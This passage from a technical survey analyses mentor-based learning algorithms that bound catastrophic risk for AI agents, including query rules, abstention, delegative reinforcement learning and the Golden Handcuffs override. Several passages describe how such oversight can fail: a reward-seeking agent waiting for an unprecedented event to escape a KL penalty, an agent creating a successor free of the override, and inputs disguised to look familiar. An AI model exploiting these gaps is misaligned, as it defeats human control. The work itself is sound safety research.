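Plaut and colleagues therefore require subconstant regret, which means that total regret over a whole run goes to zero as the planned number of rounds, T, grows. The requirement compares runs of different lengths, since regret against a perfect mentor can only accumulate within a run. An agent that will act a billion times has to be much safer in each round than one that will act a million times, and developers can achieve this by setting the algorithm's parameters according to T.

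The agent's objective is the product of its payoffs,

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T,

where μ_t is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in round t if none has happened before. The product is the chance of getting through the whole run, whether or not the risks in different rounds are independent. Regret is the logarithm of the mentor's product minus the logarithm of the agent's. If the regret is 0.01, the agent's chance of getting through is at most about one percentage point below the mentor's.

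The agent never sees these payoffs, because people can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers, and whenever it asks, it takes the action the mentor shows.

### Learning from similar cases

The mentor's answer about one input is useful for other inputs only if something connects them. Plaut and colleagues call their assumption about this local generalization. Let π(x) be the mentor's action for input x. For any two inputs x and x′, and in every round,

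|μ_t(x, π(x)) − μ_t(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs and L is a constant. If L is 1 and the inputs are 0.001 apart, an agent that treats x as the mentor would treat x′ adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk. In the paper's example, a doctor has judged that a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is safe to ignore, so a spot of 3.1 mm with the same density and location is probably safe to ignore too. The mentor may treat two similar cases differently, as long as confusing them does little harm.

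Without this assumption, a single error can be fatal, and even a very simple mentor is too hard to imitate. Suppose inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1. The range is divided into 100,000 equal sections, and the mentor approves every input except those in one section. Any departure from the mentor's choice is fatal. An agent with 3,000 queries has at most a 3 percent chance of asking about an input in the forbidden section. Over a million rounds, about ten inputs fall there, so an agent that hasn't found the section will almost certainly make a fatal error.

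### Small risks that add up

Local generalization alone is not enough if the mentor's behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues prove this with a construction that also works at realistic scale. Suppose there are again random inputs between 0 and 1, a million rounds, 3,000 queries and L = 1, and the range is divided into 6,000 equal sections. In each section, a coin toss determines which of two actions is safe, and the mentor always takes the safe one. The other action carries no risk at the edges of the section, but its risk rises steadily to 1 in 12,000 in the middle.

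The agent learns nothing about other sections from an answer in one, so it has to guess in at least 3,000 sections. It guesses wrong in about half of these, which affects about 250,000 rounds with an average risk of 1 in 24,000 per round. Its chance of getting through the whole run is about 1 in 33,000, although the mentor would certainly have got through.

The number of sections has to lie between the number of queries and the number of rounds. With fewer sections than queries, the agent could ask about them all. With a million sections, each risk would be so small that an agent that was always wrong would still avoid catastrophe at least 60 percent of the time. Whenever an algorithm's query rate goes to zero as T grows, a suitable number of sections exists, and catastrophe becomes almost certain. This holds even if the agent knows L and all the inputs in advance. The inputs are random and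 the risks never change, so the result doesn't depend on an adversary.

The construction requires a mentor whose policy contains 6,000 unrelated choices, and longer runs require more. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with finite Littlestone dimension. Finite VC dimension is enough if the adversary cannot concentrate the inputs too narrowly.

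### Random queries and unfamiliar inputs

The algorithm combines Hedge with a test for unfamiliar inputs. It first replaces the policy class with a finite list that can reproduce any policy in the class on the inputs that will arrive. In each round it then does the following:

1. With probability p, it asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
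2. Otherwise, it draws a policy at random according to the weights and notes which action that policy proposes. It then searches its record for an input within distance r on which the mentor chose the same action. If it finds none, it asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action and adds the case to the record.
3. If it finds one, it takes the proposed action without asking.

An input can therefore be close to many recorded inputs and still count as unfamiliar. If the mentor has dismissed a hundred small spots on X-rays and the policy proposes surgery for the next such spot, the agent has to ask the mentor for help.

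The proof limits both the number of mistakes and the harm from each. To limit the number, Plaut and colleagues use Russo and colleagues' analysis of queries answered before the system acts. If the list contains N policies, one of which always matches the mentor, Hedge proposes a wrong action at most (2 ln N)/p² times in expectation.

For the second half, the agent acts alone only if the mentor chose the same action for an input within distance r. By local generalization, a mistake then adds at most L × r to the risk. Multiplying the two limits gives a bound on the total regret. The same product bounds the difference between the mentor's and the agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe, so it provides no guarantee when it exceeds 1.

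The agent needs the algorithm's test for unfamiliar inputs because its first mistake could otherwise be fatal. It also needs Hedge, because it could otherwise make a minor mistake in every round, and these would add up.

The last step is to count the queries about unfamiliar inputs. The first half of the proof already limits how many of these had a wrong proposed action. Among those where the proposed action was right, any two inputs with the same action must be more than r apart, so only a limited number fit into a bounded space. For example, a line of length 1 with r = 0.0001 has room for about 10,000 per action.

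### What the guarantee is worth over a million rounds

If each input consists of n numbers, Plaut and colleagues choose p and r so that regret shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the query rate in proportion to T^(−1/(4n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, these formulas give the following values for a million rounds.

| Dimensions of the input | Distance that counts as familiar | Mistakes | Share of rounds queried | Regret |
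|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 100 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 16 | 25% | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 3.5 | 53% | 0.3 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 2 | 72% | 0.5 |

In one dimension, the agent asks for help in 10 percent of the rounds and raises the risk of catastrophe about one percentage point above the mentor's. In ten dimensions, it asks in nearly three quarters of the rounds and may still raise the risk by 50 percentage points. Matching these one-dimensional figures in ten dimensions would take a run of 10^42 rounds.

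The constants and logarithms make these figures much worse. Even for the simplest policy class, with a Littlestone dimension of 1, the proof allows about 3,000 mistakes in one dimension instead of 100. With L = 1, the regret bound is 0.3, and the agent may ask for help in up to about 12 percent of the rounds. With a Littlestone dimension of 10, the regret bound is 2.5, which guarantees nothing. A developer could lower the bound for the simplest class to 0.01 with a smaller r and a larger p, but the agent might then ask for help in about a third of the rounds.

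In ten dimensions, the regret bound with constants included is about 15. A ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 also has room for more than a million points that are over 0.27 apart, so every input in the run could be unfamiliar, and the agent may have to ask every time.

#### A cutoff becomes learnable

One result in the paper's appendix has explicit constants and covers cutoffs on a continuous risk score, which no algorithm can learn in the standard model because an adversary can keep forcing mistakes with scores ever closer to the cutoff. Under local generalization, these mistakes do little harm.

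The algorithm for this case divides the range of scores into 20,000 intervals for a run of a million rounds. The agent asks for help once in each interval and applies the answer to the whole interval. After an interval has received 50 inputs, the algorithm splits it in half, and the agent asks once in each half. Only the interval that contains the cutoff can cause mistakes. With L = 1, it causes at most 50 mistakes that each add at most 1/20,000 to the regret, then at most 50 that each add at most half as much, and so on. The total regret is at most 0.005 for any sequence of scores, and the agent asks for help at most 100,000 times.

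### Actions that change later situations

*Avoiding Catastrophe* compares the agent and the mentor on the same inputs and considers only safety. The sequel adds rewards and lets each action affect what happens next. It uses a Markov decision process, a model in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. Plaut and colleagues compare the total rewards the agent and the mentor earn when each acts separately from the same starting state. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's regret is almost as large as it can be.

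The proof consists of three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one.

The first starts from any learner that normally sees the right answer after every round. The agent queries in a random share p of the rounds and trains the learner only on those rounds. If the learner makes at most d mistakes with full feedback, the M/p formula for random review limits its expected mistakes here to d/p. The limit in the earlier paper grew with 1/p².

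The second reduction adds the test for unfamiliar inputs. The regret is still at most L × r times the number of mistakes, but any suitable learner can now replace Hedge.

This makes the guarantee much better in one dimension. For a Littlestone dimension of 1 and L = 1, the sequel's settings give a regret of about 0.03 over a million rounds, with queries in 3 to 4 percent of them, constants included. If a company can answer 30,000 queries, it can use half for random queries and half for unfamiliar inputs, which limits the added risk to about 0.9 percentage points. With 3,000 queries, the same method gives no useful guarantee. In ten dimensions, the random queries alone use 53 percent of the rounds, and the regret is still about 0.5.

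The third reduction uses the same algorithm. Plaut and colleagues apply local generalization to the next state, so that using the mentor's action from a similar state changes the next state's probabilities only slightly. Over the whole run, these changes add up to at most R, the regret from the second reduction. The agent's states therefore have almost the same distribution as the mentor's, and any difference can lower the reward by at most one unit per round. In total, the agent earns at most (T + 1) × R less than the mentor.

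With R = 0.03, the agent loses about 32,000 of a possible million units of reward, or 3 percent. If R stayed constant as runs became longer, the agent could lose a fixed share of the reward however long it ran. The agent's average reward can approach the mentor's because regret is subconstant.

Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for an agent that faces irreversible changes, infinitely many states and no resets. Earlier results with a mentor assumed a finite number of states, so the agent could ask about every one in a long enough run. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

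### Abstaining when nobody can answer

As companies deploy more agents, it may become impractical to give each one a mentor. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study an agent that has no mentor. In each round, the agent either abstains, which always earns 0, or commits to a policy it learned earlier. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy does well on inputs like those in its training data. These inputs are placed at the origin, and an input's distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar it is. The reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance. The agent sees this reward, with some noise, only when it commits.

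Two theorems show when caution is necessary and when it fails. The first concerns agents that commit in the first round whatever the input, as many standard algorithms do to try every action once. Suppose the chance that an input lies further than r from the origin is 1/r, and committing earns 1 minus the distance. The agent then loses about 1,000 or more on one input in a thousand, and about a million or more on one in a million. Because the losses grow in proportion to their rarity, the average loss from that first commitment is infinite.

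In the second theorem, every input lies at distance T from the origin. With a million rounds and L = 1, committing might earn 1 each time or lose 999,999 each time, and the agent can only find out which by trying. It may miss out on a million units of reward if it never commits, and may lose almost as much if it commits once. No algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret in this case. This is the Heaven or Hell problem with an added option to avoid both.

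Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm that experiments only where a mistake would be tolerable. It always abstains outside a trusted region of radius ln T around the origin, where T is the number of rounds (the radius is about 13.8 for a million rounds). It divides this region into small cubes. In each cube, it commits until the average reward is too low for noise or variation within the cube to explain, and from then on it abstains there.

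The regret bound grows with T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1), plus T times the probability that an input falls outside the region. In one dimension, over a million rounds, the first term is about 1.9 million, or 10,000 without the logarithms. An agent that always abstained would have a regret of at most a million. Ignoring other constants, the bound improves on that only in runs longer than about 25 million rounds. In ten dimensions, the trusted region contains about 6 × 10^16 cubes, so a million inputs could all fall into different cubes, and the agent would never learn to abstain in any of them.

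The theorem also requires inputs to be independent draws from one fixed distribution, so it doesn't cover an agent that meets ordinary inputs for six months and then a new type of task, or an attacker who deliberately sends unfamiliar inputs. The agent also has to know L and the amount of noise in the rewards. Liaw and Plaut list changing inputs and unknown constants among the remaining problems.

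They also concede that no error in their model is irreparable in every run. A loss of a million ruins a run of a million rounds, but a long enough run can absorb it. The trusted region grows with T for the same reason. In a run of 100,000 rounds, its radius is 11.5, so the agent abstains from an input at distance 12. In a run of a million rounds, the agent tries the same input and may lose as much as 12 × L. This is reasonable for financial losses but not for a patient's death, which does not become more acceptable because the system will treat more patients later.

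Abstaining must also be safe. An agent can safely leave an email unsent, but a car in fast traffic cannot safely do nothing.

### A mentor who is almost never wrong

Every guarantee that involves a mentor is relative to that mentor. If the mentor has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in each round, the chance over a million rounds is 63 percent, and an agent that adds only one percentage point to that is hardly safe. To keep the mentor's own risk over those rounds to 1 percent, the risk per round must be about 1 in 100 million. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if none exists, people should perhaps avoid the application.

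Plaut and colleagues' algorithms also require the mentor to answer before the agent acts and to always give the same answer to the same input. Cohen and colleagues' imitation learner allowed the mentor's choices to vary.

### A policy class that contains the mentor

The limit on the number of mistakes holds only if the class contains a policy that matches the mentor's behaviour. Suppose the closest policy differs from the mentor in 1 percent of a million rounds, or 10,000 rounds. With the sequel's settings for one dimension, each of these mistakes may add 0.001 to the risk. The total could then reach 10, which is too high to provide any guarantee.

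The limit on how much harm a single mistake can do doesn't depend on the class, because the agent still acts alone only when the mentor chose the same action in a similar situation. A badly chosen class therefore leads to many small risks without making any single action much more dangerous.

Even a correct class may be too large to use. For a Littlestone dimension of 10 and a million rounds, the first paper's finite list can contain up to 10^54 policies, and the algorithm has to update a weight for each one.

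### A distance that reflects danger

The agent doesn't need to know L, but the guarantee depends on it. If an action can go from perfectly safe to certainly fatal over a distance of 0.001, L is at least 1,000. In the one-dimensional example with 30,000 queries, the bound on the added risk then rises from 0.009 to 9. To bring it back to 0.009, the agent would have to ask for help in about 950,000 of the million rounds.

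For software agents, actions with similar descriptions can have very different consequences. The commands to delete "backup-old" and "backup" differ by four characters, but the first removes a redundant copy and the second removes the only copy. Plaut and colleagues reply that inputs can have any numerical representation, and a good one would place such cases far apart. The agent doesn't need to know the representation, as long as it can find out how far the current input is from the nearest relevant case. They acknowledge that this amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and that building one is a major open problem.

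A richer representation also tends to have more dimensions. Language models often represent text with a thousand numbers or more. With a thousand dimensions, under the sequel's formula, the agent asks for help in 99 percent of a million rounds. Real inputs may vary in far fewer ways, and Plaut and colleagues expect that starting with past examples could significantly reduce the number of queries. But their theorems cover an agent that starts with no examples.

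An error in the distance measure is more serious when it makes the detector classify an unfamiliar input as familiar, because the agent then acts alone and nothing limits the harm. The opposite error wastes one query. The theorem allows an adversary to choose the inputs but assumes the adversary cannot cause such errors, for example by wording a dangerous request to resemble requests the mentor has approved.

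## Bayesian agents that defer to a mentor

Plaut and colleagues' agent decides whether to ask for help by measuring how far an input lies from earlier ones, so its guarantee depends on a good measure of distance. In another line of research, the agent instead starts with a prior, which assigns a weight to each of a set of possible worlds. It updates these weights the way Cohen and colleagues' imitation learner updates the weights on its models of the mentor, and it asks for help when its next action would be dangerous in a world it can't yet rule out. Unlike the imitation learner, this agent pursues rewards, so it can outperform the mentor.

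### Traps and sane advisors

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state that, once entered, makes regret grow in proportion to the length of the run. Hell in the Heaven or Hell problem is an example. Algorithms that explore at random, as many do in theories with repeated episodes, eventually enter every trap they encounter.

Kosoy's agent has N hypotheses, each of which describes how the world responds to actions and how a human advisor behaves in it. The numbers of states and actions are finite. The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state must take a best long-term action with a probability above some ε. Any action the advisor might take is therefore safe, which gives the agent a test for its own plans:

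1. At the start of each interval of fixed length, it draws a hypothesis according to the weights and plans to follow the best policy for that hypothesis.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, it acts. Otherwise it delegates, and the advisor chooses.
3. It updates the weights and deletes any hypothesis whose weight has fallen below a threshold η.

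Suppose a robot on a spacecraft wants to open a valve. Under nine of its ten hypotheses the advisor sometimes opens this valve, and under the tenth the advisor never does. The robot lets the advisor choose the action. If the advisor opens the valve, the robot rules out the tenth hypothesis. If the advisor keeps doing something else, the tenth becomes more probable.

Each delegation therefore provides at least about ηε of information on average. Since the agent's initial uncertainty is only ln N, the expected number of delegations is at most about ln N/(ηε). For ten hypotheses with η = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, this bound is about 2,300. Deleting unlikely hypotheses prevents a far-fetched one from making the agent ask the mentor for help forever, but the agent may delete the true hypothesis. The chance of that is at most 9 percent in this example.

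Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy from the first step, so entering a trap counts in full. A discount factor γ makes a reward n steps away count γⁿ times as much as one now, which gives the agent a horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps. With regret scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it is at most a constant times

(N⁶ × ln N × (1/ε + A) × (t + 1) × (1 − γ))^(1/4),

where A is the number of actions and t measures the cost of a recoverable mistake. With ten hypotheses, two actions, ε = 0.1 and t = 0, and ignoring the constant, the bound falls to 0.1 only at a horizon of about 280 billion steps. In such a run, the agent has at most a 20 percent chance of delegating more than 2.8 million times, or once in 100,000 steps. Human effort is a small problem here compared with the length of the run.

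### Catastrophes the advisor cannot prevent

The condition on the advisor is stricter than it looks. If a disaster could strike at any moment, every delay in preventing it destroys some long-term value, so a sane advisor would already have to know the best way to prevent it. People may want an AI system's help because they lack that knowledge.

Kosoy's companion essay, *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL*, divides states into safe, dangerous and corrupt. In safe states the advisor must avoid losing long-term value, but in dangerous states it may lose a little at each step. The agent's regret depends on how often catastrophes occur and how long the best policy takes to reach a safe state.

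In the essay's example, ending the danger requires a code of n binary digits. At each step, someone adds or erases a digit, with a small risk of catastrophe. The advisor adds and erases at random, but can tell a correct code from a wrong one. With 30 digits and a risk of 1 in 30⁵ (about 24 million) per step, the advisor alone needs on the order of a billion steps, so a catastrophe is practically certain. The agent has a short list of candidate codes and can write each one out for the advisor to judge.

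The essay proves that the agent's risk of catastrophe shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of digits in the code, as codes get longer and the risk per step falls. At 30 digits that is 43 percent, ignoring constants, although the best policy would run a risk of about one in 800,000. The theorem shows that an agent can succeed where its advisor almost certainly fails, but the advantage comes from the agent's short list of candidate codes, since considering every possible code would mean a billion hypotheses.

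### Pessimism about unknown unknowns

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) allow infinitely many possible worlds, in which the future may depend on the whole history. Their agent ranks the worlds from most to least likely and keeps the top ones until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 0.95. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these worlds.

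Pessimism makes the agent avoid anything new, so it needs a mentor to show it what works. At each step, the agent randomly draws one model of the world and one of the mentor according to their weights, and calculates the reward the mentor would get in that world. It defers to the mentor if this reward exceeds the pessimistic estimate of its own reward by more than a random margin, or if the pessimistic estimate is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability of deferring goes to zero.

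Their safety theorem concerns unprecedented events. For any event E that a program can recognise quickly enough, the set of worlds includes one that behaves exactly like the true world until E happens and pays nothing afterwards. Until then, the two worlds predict the same observations, so no evidence can separate them. As long as the agent keeps the second world in its top set, causing E has a pessimistic value of zero, and the agent either does something else or defers. The probability that it ever causes E before the mentor does is at most

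(1 − β)/(c × w),

where w is the prior weight of the true world and c is the weight of the second world relative to it. If w is one in a thousand and c one in a million, limiting this probability to 1 percent requires the agent to ignore no more than about one part in 100 billion of its beliefs. A period of mentor-led action beforehand would help by raising w.

The agent doesn't just copy the mentor, however large β is. If the mentor tosses a fair coin between an action that earns 1 and one that earns ½, the agent learns to prefer the first. But Cohen and Hutter give no bounds for runs of a particular length, and the agent can be computed in practice only for very simple sets of worlds.

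### The Golden Handcuffs agent

The Golden Handcuffs agent, a 2026 design, replaces the worst case over a set of worlds with a weighted average. Its true rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number. As good rewards accumulate, the agent comes to expect them from familiar behaviour, while still assigning some probability to a new scheme leading to −L.

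Suppose the agent has been earning 0.8 per step and finds a scheme that appears to earn 1 per step. It assigns a one-in-a-million probability to worlds in which the scheme brings −L forever after. If L is 2 million, the scheme has an expected value of about 1 − 2 = −1, and the agent keeps its current policy. Whenever the best available policy has an expected value of −1 or less, a simple override gives control to a mentor. There may be several mentors, human or automated.

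#### When the mentors act

The mentors also act at random times so that the agent can learn from them. At step t, if no mentor is already in control, a mentor takes over with probability t^(−1/3) and acts for ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps. With γ = 0.99, this gives the following schedule.

| Step | Chance that a rollout starts | Length of the rollout | Share of steps the mentors take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 115 | 92% |
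| 1 million | 1% | 230 | 70% |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 345 | 26% |
| 10¹² | 0.01% | 461 | 4% |

At step one million, the agent acts alone for about 100 steps on average and a mentor then acts for 230, so mentors act 70 percent of the time. An agent that takes one action a second would reach step 10¹² after about 32,000 years. With γ = 0.999, each mentor rollout lasts ten times as long, and mentors act 96 percent of the time at step one million.

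The rollouts are long because a short one would give little information about what a mentor can achieve. At γ = 0.99, a reward after 230 steps counts only a tenth as much as one at the start, so a rollout of that length covers about nine tenths of the mentor's value. Later rollouts are longer and cover more.

The override adds takeovers to this schedule. These last at most L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w) steps in total in expectation, however long the run, where w is again the prior weight of the true world. If the shortest program for the true world has 100 bits, w is about 2^(−100). With L = 2 million and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 14 billion steps.

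#### The capability theorem

In the capability theorem, the agent's shortfall at each step is the amount, if any, by which its expected future value falls below the best mentor's. For fixed L, γ and w, the expected sum of squared shortfalls over T steps grows no faster than T^(2/3) × ln T, so the average squared shortfall goes to zero. The proof relies on the standard result that a Bayesian agent's total squared error in predicting the consequences of its actual behaviour is at most ln(1/w). That behaviour includes the rollouts, so the agent must eventually predict correctly what the mentors would earn.

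Unlike Cohen and Hutter's bound, this one is finite for every run length, but it also contains the square of L. In the example with L = 2 million and a single mentor, it guarantees nothing until about 10⁴⁵ steps, and with L = 1,000 it guarantees nothing until about 2 × 10²⁵ steps. Doubling L makes the run needed for a given average about 64 times as long.

The theorem also compares the agent with the mentors only from the agent's present situation, so it omits the loss from any trap the agent has already entered. Cohen and Hutter's performance theorem omits this loss too, whereas Kosoy's regret includes it. The Golden Handcuffs agent therefore depends on its safety theorem for protection against irreversible errors.

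#### No simple unprecedented event

An event, in this theory, is anything that a program can check from the history and the next action. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, give the example of an action that will probably send an email to the White House. The complexity K of an event is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises it. According to the safety theorem, there is a constant C such that, if

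L ≥ 2^(K + C),

the agent never causes the event on its own until a mentor has caused it.

Suppose an agent pays invoices, and no payment in its history exceeds £40,000. A payment of more than £1 million would be a simple unprecedented event, because a short program can compare an amount with a round number. The prior therefore includes worlds that match everything so far but give a reward of −L forever after the first such payment. If these worlds have a combined weight of at least one in a million, setting L to 2 million makes the expected reward from the payment −1 or less. The agent then either chooses something better or defers to a mentor. Nobody has to anticipate large payments or tell the agent that they are dangerous.

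Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight of such worlds and doubles the L the agent needs. To prevent an event with a 50-bit description, L must be at least about 10¹⁵ × 2^C. An L this large also raises the limit on takeovers and makes the capability bound far weaker.

The theorem also covers repetitions. If L is 1,000 times the minimum for some event, the event must have happened about 36 times before the agent may cause it, so a single lapse by a mentor doesn't immediately permit the agent to do the same.

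The general version of the theorem doesn't name an event. It measures a moment's novelty by the probability that a random program, reading the history one bit at a time, halts exactly at that moment. Along any history, these probabilities add up to less than 1, so only a limited number of moments can be very novel. Some of these moments are harmless. For example, step one million has a short description, so with a large enough L the agent would hand over control at that step even if nothing unusual was happening.

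### Every world, weighted by a prior

These theorems differ in how much they depend on the prior. Kosoy first bounds the average regret over the N hypotheses, then multiplies by N to bound the regret on each one, since a single hypothesis could account for all the regret. Cohen and Hutter's risk bound contains 1/w, while the Golden Handcuffs bounds on takeovers and performance contain ln(1/w). If the true world takes 100 more bits to describe, 1/w is multiplied by about 10³⁰, but ln(1/w) increases by only about 69.

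All of these bounds are worst-case in the sense that they hold for every world in the class, including worlds with traps and worlds that react to the agent. But they are strong only for worlds to which the prior gives substantial weight, and they do not apply to worlds outside the class.

The Golden Handcuffs safety theorem, by contrast, holds on every possible history, because its proof compares weights only within the prior and does not involve the true world. If the prior omits the true world, the agent may earn little or call the mentors far too often, but it still will not be the first to cause a simple event. This is close to a worst-case guarantee in the full sense used in online learning.

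Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, consider it implausible that a practical prior contains the truth, because the world includes the agent itself and other systems at least as complex. They also show how much a badly weighted prior can matter, even when it includes the true type of world. Their agents, which have no mentor, choose between two options that give a reward of 1 with probabilities of 30 and 70 percent. In risky worlds, the 70 percent option occasionally loses 1,000. When 99 percent of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that knew this suffered a catastrophe in 4 percent of runs, compared with 65 percent for an agent that thought only 1 percent were risky.

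An agent that assigned no odds to the two types of world and assumed the worse one also had a rate of 4 percent. But when 99 percent of worlds were safe, its median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the right prior.

A prior over all computable worlds gives each of them some weight, but how much depends on the choice of programming language. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports that a bad choice of language can keep AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent with such a prior, from ever learning to act optimally. Better exploration can fix this. The mentor rollouts provide some exploration, but they test only what the mentors would do.

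### Computability

No computer can run the Golden Handcuffs agent, because its prior covers every computable world and the resulting averages can't be calculated exactly. Cohen and Hutter's restriction to events that a program can recognise quickly would help, but the agent's designers say the algorithm would still be very slow. They see some hope in research suggesting that neural networks succeed because they approximate this kind of prior. But an approximation might leave out exactly the worlds where everything goes well until a new event occurs. The designers call for experiments to test whether any value of L gives acceptable safety and performance on real tasks.

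Cohen and colleagues show that such a prior can also weaken a common safeguard in training language models, a penalty for departing too far from a base model that imitates people. In a new situation, an ideal Bayesian imitator can't rule out simple behaviour that the people would never show. A reward-seeking agent can exploit this doubt by waiting for a simple unprecedented event and then switching to a policy that maximises reward. The penalty for switching stays small, and more training data raises it only extremely slowly. The Golden Handcuffs agent has the same doubts, but they give it a reason to avoid the new situation because it imagines losses there.

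### Safe mentors

In the example schedule, the mentors take about three quarters of the first million steps. The safety theorem doesn't cover any catastrophe they cause. With several mentors, the capability theorem compares the agent with the best of them, but the least careful one can set a harmful precedent for the agent.

Mentors also take over in the middle of the agent's work. A mentor who would never start a risky transfer may have to finish or cancel one that the agent has prepared. The designers note that each mentor inherits the past actions of the agent and the other mentors, and leave open whether mentors can stay safe under those conditions.

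### Harm that is simple and new

The theorem offers little protection against harm that has happened often before. If mentors regularly delete files, deletion is not an unprecedented event. Deleting the last copy of a company's records might be unprecedented, but the guarantee helps only if a short program can determine from the agent's history that no other copy exists.

Simple unprecedented events are also often good. If no mentor has ever solved a problem, "the problem is solved" may be such an event, and then the agent will not be the first to solve it. The designers acknowledge that this blocks some benign actions and can keep the agent from outperforming its mentors. They suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors, provided that somebody can verify their safety.

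The mentors also cannot expect to finish early. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets. The Golden Handcuffs theorem limits how often the override calls a mentor, but not when, so a mentor may have to be available for the whole run.

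A mentor's control over the agent may not be enough either. The agent could create a successor that has neither the imagined penalty nor the override, and the mentor may be unable to stop that successor even after taking control of the original agent. The designers list finding ways to prevent this among the problems still to solve.

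## When the overseen system reacts and the reviewer errs

Many of the guarantees so far hold against an adversary who knows the algorithm and picks the worst possible inputs, but real oversight can be harder still. Attackers and users respond to how a company monitors its agents, so a different policy would have led to different inputs. The theorems assume that reviewers' verdicts are correct, but reviewers make mistakes, and make more of them when they are tired. Other AI systems can also change a model's answer to a question without changing the question.

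### Low regret with a bad outcome

Suppose a company decides each day whether to review its agent's payments strictly or leniently. If it was strict on both of the previous two days, attackers stay away, and the company earns ½ if it is strict today and 1 if it is lenient, because leniency saves the cost of the reviews. If it was lenient on either of those days, attackers are active and the company earns 0 whichever it chooses.

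A company that is always strict earns 150 over 300 days. Its regret is also 150, because regret is calculated with the attackers' behaviour held fixed, and against that behaviour a lenient policy would have earned 1 every day. A company that repeats a cycle of two strict days and one lenient day earns only 100 but has zero regret. To keep regret near zero, a company has to be lenient almost every time the attackers stay away, and each lenient day brings them back for two days.

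Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed policy regret as a better measure. Let f_t(x₁, …, x_t) be the loss in round t after the learner has taken actions x₁ to x_t. Ordinary regret compares the learner's total loss with the sum of

f_t(x₁, …, x_{t−1}, y),

where y is a fixed alternative action. Policy regret compares it with the sum of

f_t(y, …, y),

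the losses the learner would have had if it had chosen y from the start and the adversary had reacted to that. In the example, the policy regret of the strict company is 0 and that of the company with the three-day cycle is 50. Against an oblivious adversary the two measures are equal.

Arora and colleagues add that an algorithm can achieve low ordinary regret by causing the fixed rules it is compared with to perform badly. For example, a monitor has no regret if it keeps provoking attacks that no fixed rule could have stopped.

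The company example adapts one from *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018), which shows that the two measures can be incompatible. For some payoffs, every sequence of actions with sublinear regret by one measure has regret proportional to T by the other.

### What an adversary with a long memory can do

No algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against an adversary who remembers everything. Suppose an attacker tests the company once, in the first round. If the company is lenient, the attacker stays and causes a loss of 1 in every later round, whatever the company does. If it is strict, the attacker never returns. A second kind of attacker does the reverse and stays only if the company is strict. The company doesn't know which kind it faces, as in the Heaven or Hell problem, but with an adversary in place of an unknown world. Its best first move is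 a coin toss, which gives an expected policy regret of about 500,000 over a million rounds, even though its ordinary regret is zero.

A repair exists if the adversary's reactions depend only on the learner's last m actions. The learner divides the run into batches longer than m rounds, keeps one action for a whole batch, and then updates once, using the average loss. Earlier choices can affect only the first m rounds of a batch. In the remaining rounds, the adversary behaves as if the learner had always used its current action. If the original algorithm has a regret of at most R(J) over J rounds, the version with batches of length τ has a policy regret of at most

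τ × R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

The table gives this bound for two options and a million rounds, with the best batch length and a standard algorithm that receives only the loss of the option it chose.

| Earlier rounds the adversary reacts to | Rounds per batch | Limit on policy regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 | 40,000 |
| 10 | 350 | 87,000 |
| 100 | 1,600 | 190,000 |
| 1,000 | 7,400 | 410,000 |

The same algorithm's ordinary regret is at most about 3,100. For a fixed memory, the bound in the table grows as T^(2/3). *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) shows that this rate is the best possible for a learner that sees only the losses of the actions it chooses and incurs an extra loss whenever it switches actions. This switching penalty is a very mild form of reaction. A learner that sees the losses of all actions can achieve regret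 that grows as √T despite the penalty.

Attackers may also be less hostile than these theorems assume, since most want to gain something and don't care about the company's regret. Arora and colleagues offer a second repair for this case. They prove that if both sides use low-regret algorithms whose behaviour changes only slightly when the last m observations change, both also have low policy regret with respect to the last m actions. Hedge is stable in this sense. If the attackers use it too, reactions to the last ten actions add a term of about 10,000 over a million rounds, times a factor that depends on the payoffs. The result does not cover an attacker who tests the company once and never reconsiders, because that attacker is not using a low-regret algorithm.

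### An assistant whose user's wishes react

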